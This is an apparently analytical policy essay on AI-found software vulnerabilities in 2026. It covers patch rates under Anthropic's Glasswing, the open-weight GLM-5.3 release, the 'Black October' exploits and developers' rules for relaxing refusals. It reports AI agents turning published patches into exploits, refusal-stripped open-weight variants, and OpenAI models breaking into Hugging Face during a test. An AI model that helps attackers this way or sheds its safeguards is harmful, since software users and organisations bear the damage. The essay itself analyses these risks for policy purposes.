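Glasswing's partners had much longer. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The most important figure here is how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed, but Anthropic does not appear to have published it.

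The figures for open-source software are better documented and much less encouraging. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. If fixing that 14 percent took the full 45 days since the launch, and maintainers continued at the same pace, 62 percent would still have been unfixed when GLM-5.3 came out. This rough estimate may be too high, because many of the reports were only days or weeks old and Anthropic may have missed unannounced fixes. However, users also have to install a fix before it protects them.

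Later counts look worse. Of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had disclosed by early June, maintainers had fixed 97. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of fixes in the ledger rose from 202 to 217, while the number of findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966. Patrick Garrity, who did the count, thinks this looks like "a staggering failure".

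Garrity's criticism is fair for volunteer-run projects, but 217 can't be the total number of fixes for Glasswing, since Mozilla alone fixed more than that. The ledger seems to cover only Anthropic's own scan of open-source code, and it probably misses some fixes there too, because Garrity traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

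The main obstacle to patching was people's time. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. In October it launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The curl project rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, and confirmed six, all of low severity.

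Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's security tool fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. So defenders could have done some of the repairs without access to Mythos Preview, though they would still have wanted attackers kept from using it in the meantime.

OpenAI ran similar efforts. In April it trained a version of GPT-5.4 to refuse defenders less often, as Willison noted at the time. Its Daybreak programme works with companies, governments and foundations to find and fix flaws. OpenAI does not appear to have published a total for Daybreak comparable to Anthropic's ledger, so outsiders can't tell how much the programme fixed before the end of August.

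Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Its October update contained more than 1,400 and its November update nearly 1,100. About half of the year's fixes therefore reached users after GLM-5.3's weights were public, though Microsoft may have found many of the flaws earlier.

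### Black October

In early October, a little over a month after the release of GLM-5.3, Lambert claimed that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine." He expected more attacks, but thought they would continue existing trends at a faster pace rather than bring a sudden jump in risk. He also argued that people who warned of disaster had made a prediction that events could now prove wrong.

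His evidence doesn't quite support the claim about April. Attackers who got GLM-5.3 in September faced software that defenders had been repairing for almost five months. A leak in April would have come before nearly all of those repairs. Lambert had raised this point himself in the spring. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he called it "a total blessing" that open-weight models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, and asked how much people could clean up with months of private access. The calm in September is evidence about April only if defenders could fix little in that time.

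The calm ended on 20 October, when the developers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites whose language is known, announced an emergency update for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that the developers had given 18 hours' notice so that website owners could prepare, but someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, and others used AI to work out the details from it. A security company then published its own fix six hours early. Several European governments took websites offline.

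In the same week, GitLab fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score, and Oracle fixed one in Java that scored 9.1 out of 10. Browser makers also learned that an Indian authority had issued encryption keys so short that one was the number 4, and intruders broke into LiteLLM, which many programs use to connect to AI models. People in the industry began calling the month "Black October".

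Defenders made most of the discoveries that alarmed people. Sundararajan's *Black October* credits the discovery of the PHP flaws to the firm Calif, which used OpenAI's frontier models under a programme called Patch the Planet, and to Google's Wiz, which used in-house models. Researchers had suspected as early as 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never got one to work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that Claude apparently helped find many of the flaws in Microsoft's October update. Whoever found the GitLab and Java flaws probably used AI too.

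None of these accounts credits an open-weight model with a major discovery that month. The disclosures resulted largely from the searching that the delay was supposed to allow, but they came about eight weeks too late to be finished before GLM-5.3 was available.

Attackers used AI as well. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that a criminal's AI agents had broken into more than 100 companies, and that another hacker had automated attacks on hundreds of organisations with a tool called ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that, in November, Google and its subsidiary Mandiant described at least one operation in which AI agents turned newly released patches into working attacks with no human involved. These summaries don't name the models, so we can't tell from them whether the attackers had switched to open-weight ones.

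Attackers can turn a published fix into an attack because the fix shows where the flaw was, and this is a serious problem for the head-start argument. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains that in Epoch AI's Firefox attacks, GLM-5.3 started from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The paper calls the time between those two events the patch gap.

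This makes the months before an open-weight model catches up the safest time to publish fixes. A fix that Mozilla published in May could help only attackers who could build an exploit themselves or get a strong closed model to build one. If the same fix were published in September, anyone with about $1,000 might be able to exploit the flaw before users received the update. Flaws that defenders found during the head start but fixed afterwards therefore carry extra risk, and Anthropic's ledger suggests there are many.

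By 30 October Lambert had partly changed his mind. He now gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe. He expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He still saw a difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and he had seen only the first.

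### Did the danger fail to appear, or did the delay work?

Visible harm from the October flaws was limited at first. Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had heard of some successful break-ins. But the security firm Hunt.io told Reuters (*AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*) that the criminals it tracked still seemed to have no working tool a day after the announcement. By mid-November, about 95,000 vulnerabilities had received official identifiers in 2026, according to Hackaday, but only about 200 were on the US government's list of those attackers are known to have used.

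One explanation is that AI finds flaws faster than criminals can profit from them. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, told Reuters that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to use. The PHP flaws fit this explanation in one respect, because they stayed unpatched for almost eight weeks after GLM-5.3 came out and there is no public sign that anyone used the model to find them first.

The slow repair of open-source software is another reason to doubt that the delay helped much. If maintainers fixed only a small share of the flaws Mythos Preview found in that software, those repairs can't explain why attackers did so little damage in September.

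The other explanation is that developers patched the most valuable targets during the delay. Glasswing's partners include the makers of the most widely used operating systems and browsers, who can update millions of machines at once. A criminal who tried GLM-5.3 on an up-to-date browser in September may have failed because of fixes made since April. Epoch AI's results hint at this, since its Firefox attacks relied on flaws that already had a public fix.

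VulnCheck's data on exploitation don't show which of these explanations is right. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic, and Garrity takes this as a sign that the vulnerabilities weren't much use to attackers. But attackers also ignore a flaw when most users have already installed the fix. The share exploited, 0.45 percent, is higher than the roughly 0.2 percent for all of the year's vulnerabilities, though the figures come from different lists and two cases are too few for a comparison.

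It may also be too early to tell. One quiet month is weak evidence of safety, because espionage is meant to stay hidden and criminals need time to build a new model into their operations. In November, Google revealed that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a previously unknown flaw in VMware's vCenter software since at least early September. Nothing links that operation to GLM-5.3, but it was under way when Lambert wrote that little had changed in public, and nobody outside the group seems to have known about it.

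The people running the two head-start programmes have become less hopeful about patching. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the PHP disclosures that he no longer thinks all the bugs can be fixed, and that defenders will have to find a different approach. Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, wrote that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure, as UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) reports. Both companies sell security products, so they stand to gain from alarm. Prince is more optimistic, and expects the industry to have cleaned up much of the mess after a couple of very bad years.

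Researchers could get better evidence by running GLM-5.3 on important software as it stood on 7 April and on the versions people were actually using on 28 August. If the model could exploit 100 flaws in the April versions but only 30 in the August ones, the delay would have removed most of an attacker's opportunities. If it could still exploit 95 in August, the repairs would have made little difference, and Lambert's guess about April would look much stronger. The researchers would have to allow for fixes the model had learned about in training.

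It would also help to compare software makers that got Mythos Preview in April with those that got it later or not at all. If attacks on the second group rose more sharply after August, early access probably protected the first. Anthropic chose large, well-defended partners, so the comparison should use how much each group's losses changed rather than how large they were.

Uren doubted from the start that holding a model back for 90 days would achieve as much as people hoped. In Lawfare, he proposed that governments track how many unknown flaws each new model reveals, how severe they are, whether the number is rising or falling, and whether vendors fix them. A falling number would suggest that Stamos's finite pool of flaws is running out and that a few months of delay can be enough. If each new model reveals as many serious flaws as the last, defenders will need the same head start every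 time.

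## Should developers relax refusals once open models catch up?

Once an open-weight model does a task as well as a closed one, attackers can use the open-weight model instead, while the closed model's refusals still get in the way of honest users. One possible conclusion is that closed models need to refuse only what open-weight models cannot already do. Other people want to limit open-weight releases instead.

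### What the developers' own rules allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, then judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". It also promises to share information supporting this last claim.

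OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it is very easy to meet when the rival model has open weights, because almost any filter on a closed model is more protective than safeguards that users can remove. The condition about overall risk is therefore nearly the only real constraint.

The clause also covers a whole "capability area", such as cybersecurity. In the summer of 2026, open-weight models had nearly caught up at finding flaws but not at building exploits. A developer that responded by relaxing all its cybersecurity refusals would also have given attackers exploits they could not get elsewhere.

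OpenAI doesn't change its danger thresholds when other developers' models improve. It rates a model as High in biology if the model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Better open-weight models can therefore change the safeguards OpenAI requires, but not whether a model meets the threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the company more discretion. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" if similar models have few protections. It also considers other factors, such as how well its own safeguards work. But the clause doesn't include promises like OpenAI's to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

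Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to argue that its models add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, the company must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must agree, as well as the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company's regular risk reports assess overall risk as well as marginal risk.

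Anthropic plans to keep its protections against helping with known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever other companies do. Its table of capability thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, the field where open-weight models have most clearly caught up, so Anthropic is freer under its policy to relax its protections in that field. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost.

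Meta's earlier framework came closest to the simple rule of relaxing refusals once open models catch up. Whether it classed a model as critical depended on whether a catastrophe would happen without that particular model, so a model could leave the critical class if an equally capable rival existed. That wording predates Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

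OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, but in the second half of 2026 it announced stricter precautions instead. In August it was rewriting its framework and applying tougher safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the company could meet its safety standards. OpenAI was responding largely to the behaviour of its own models, so these decisions don't show that it rejects the argument about rivals.

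Companies already use the same reasoning less formally, as Reflection AI did when it rated Beam's biological risk as limited. Anthropic used it to call the hole in Fable 5's safeguards minor, but closed the hole anyway.

### What would relaxing them cost?

The main benefit of the rule is that models would refuse fewer honest users. Hugging Face's security team could have used a closed model to analyse the break-in at the company, and biologists would meet fewer pointless refusals. A developer that keeps its weights private can also reverse its decision, unlike a company that has published them.

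Refusals may still prevent some harm even when an open-weight model is just as good, because some attackers won't switch to it. Suppose a closed model refuses 1,000 attackers, of whom 600 switch to the open-weight model and 400 carry on unaided. Attackers succeed 3 percent of the time with either model and 1 percent of the time without one. Then 22 attacks succeed, compared with 30 if the closed model had helped everyone. In this example, refusals prevent about a quarter of the attacks even though the open-weight model has no protection. Google is therefore too pessimistic about refusals when it writes that some protections reduce risk for society only if all relevant developers provide similar ones.

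The benefit depends on how many attackers fail to switch, and switching is getting easier. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. An unskilled attacker doesn't need to know how to remove refusals, though running the largest models privately still takes expensive hardware. If 900 of the 1,000 attackers switched, refusals would prevent only two of the 30 attacks.

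A developer could relax its refusals and still monitor for attacks. If it dropped all its safeguards, it would lose the chance to notice an attack and warn the victims. In the first version of the example, where 600 attackers switch, answering everyone would lead to fewer successful attacks than refusing if the developer could stop more than about 27 percent of the attackers for good. Banning them wouldn't be enough, because they could then turn to the open-weight model. The developer would have to get them arrested or warn the victims in time.

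Keeping attackers on a service where developers can monitor them is a reasonable idea, but for now it is a weak argument for answering their requests. Nothing in the public record suggests that developers can stop attackers often enough this way. The hacker who broke into 14 companies carried on after being flagged each time.

The developer could also be wrong about what the open-weight model can do. Suppose the closed model solves 44 of 100 test tasks and the open-weight model solves 40. That difference is not statistically significant, but the closed model's true lead could be as large as 18 percentage points. Narrowing the margin of error to five points would take roughly 750 tasks. A developer that relaxed its refusals whenever it found no significant difference would have an incentive to run small tests.

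A better rule would require developers to justify relaxing refusals one step at a time. The case for relaxing them is fairly good for requests to find flaws in code, since open-weight models already do this well and defenders need it constantly. It is much weaker for exploits against well-defended targets. In biology, nobody has measured how much more a frontier model helps than an open-weight one, and if a developer relaxed refusals too early, people would keep what they had learned even after the refusals were restored.

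### How small increases add up

Relaxing refusals once open-weight models catch up would add no risk if closed models answered only requests that open-weight models could already handle equally well, and if every attacker switched models after a refusal. In practice, developers will accept a model that is roughly as dangerous as what is already available, so each release could be slightly more dangerous than the last and raise the baseline for the next.

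Suppose the chance of a major attack is 2 percent a year. Three developers each release a model without safeguards, after checking that it would raise the existing risk by no more than a quarter.

| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Increase over existing risk | Increase over the original 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2.0% | 2.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Developer B | 2.5% | 3.1% | 25% | 56% |
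| Developer C | 3.1% | 3.9% | 25% | 95% |

Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution modest, but together they have nearly doubled the risk. After ten such releases, the risk would be almost 19 percent a year.

A fixed baseline would stop this ratchet. If every developer had to compare its model with the original 2 percent, A would pass, but B and C would fail. OpenAI's biology threshold has a fixed baseline, and so does Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But the clauses that let companies take account of their rivals use today's world as the baseline, so they could still allow the ratchet.

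Anthropic's word "unavoidably" matters because the risk from published weights is permanent, whereas the developer of a closed model can restore its safeguards at any time. If developers A and B run closed models, developer C shouldn't treat the risk they add as permanent, because all three could agree to reduce it. A developer that wants to justify weaker refusals should therefore point only to models whose weights are already public.

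A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If A, B and C have all published their weights, a fourth developer with a similar closed model would have to keep refusing, even though most attackers could get the same help from the published models. So the ratchet is a better argument for restraint by developers who publish weights than for refusals by a closed developer that arrives later.

### The fight over open releases

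Some American companies have apparently pressed for a ban on open-weight models, which goes much further than restraint. Uren cites a source close to the Trump administration who told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies lobby the administration for a ban every three to five months. This claim rests on one anonymous source, and "allies" could mean almost anyone.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that the models make advanced AI more accessible, increase transparency and help people find and repair vulnerabilities. They also wrote that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models.

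Hugging Face's experience that month shows that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, but not that everyone needs the weights at the same time.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later, Amodei published his statement opposing a ban. In it, he also disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, saying the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Both sides have a point, since outside researchers can study an open-weight model's safeguards more thoroughly, but what they learn can't protect the copies people have already downloaded.

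Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more alarmed. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, he warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that he linked to the model's launch page. OpenAI competes with Z.ai. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

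Brockman was right about GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits, though it is still unclear how much the model has added to actual attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm might exceed the threat, given how badly Kimi K3 had done at building exploits, but Brockman was writing about GLM-5.3, which was much better at it.

### Keeping open models behind on purpose

A less drastic proposal would let developers publish weights only some time after closed models have reached the same ability. Brooks (2025), who opposes the idea, reports in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that some AI researchers have called for enforced gaps of this kind, or "precautionary friction". He thinks companies were already moving towards such a gap voluntarily. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, and released the stronger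 GPT-5 two days later.

A delay would give defenders more time to prepare. If a rule had added 90 days to the 4.7 months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, defenders who halve their exposure every two months would have had 7 percent of it left instead of 20 percent. Those who need a year to halve it would still have had 64 percent left instead of 76 percent. A longer delay would help the slower group more, but honest users would also have to wait longer.

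Enforcing a lag would also be difficult, because a developer may learn that a model breaks the rule only after training it. GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench was more than double GLM-5.2's, even though Z.ai had not set out to improve exploit building that much. A model that is safely behind at release may also not stay behind, because others can train it further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so another company with enough computing power and expertise could have tried the same thing.

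Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and former head of public policy at Stability AI, argues against any deliberate lag. He thinks it would create "digital feudalism", in which businesses, researchers and public agencies have to rent their most important tools from a few companies. With open weights, they can inspect a model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own work and keep their data private. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

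He also argues that model developers are only one line of defence. Banks can block transactions, software companies can patch flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. He thinks restrictions on releases should be a last resort, used only when there is solid evidence of a risk that nobody can reduce more easily by other means.

Part of his case is weaker now. He wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", but a year later GLM-5.3 could cheaply produce working attacks on Firefox. His warning about dependence looks stronger now, because in June 2026 one government's decision cut off customers around the world from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

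Brooks and Amodei agree more than this dispute suggests. Brooks would accept a requirement for outside evaluations before release, with results sent to bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and Amodei wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. They would probably disagree about what should happen when a model does badly. A sensible starting point is a short delay during which defenders get the model first. Honest users would wait weeks for access instead of losing it permanently. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 has shown that a developer can do this, though the delay would have to be longer than Z.ai's.

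### What one country can do

The leading open-weight models come from China, so American rules on publishing weights would not apply to their developers. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation and raised the prospect of putting companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Such measures could make it harder for a company to build its next model, as the later limits on foreign data centres may be doing, but they can't withdraw models it has already released.

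An American ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect people who obey it. Hugging Face would have lost the model it used to investigate the break-in to its systems, while a criminal group could have kept using its copy. Uren opposes an outright ban because these models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and do security work that American closed models refuse.

Rules for hosting companies might achieve more. Few people own enough hardware to run the largest models, so governments could require companies that host these models or rent out chips to check their customers and watch for misuse. That would restore some monitoring even for models with public weights. An attacker could still use a host in another country, but that would be somewhat less convenient and perhaps slower.

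Beijing has more direct power over the releases. Uren cites reports that it was considering export controls on AI technology, including open-weight models. He doubts that Beijing will stay comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove, and he expects frequent releases of highly capable models to end. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to resist. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in late 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models".

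Chinese controls alone might not be enough either. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that in August Meta announced a renewed focus on open-weight models and promised to publish the weights of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Attackers can use whichever capable model comes out first. If the United States required open-weight models to stay twelve months behind the strongest models and Chinese developers published after five months, attackers would wait only five months, and American developers would lose users to Chinese competitors.
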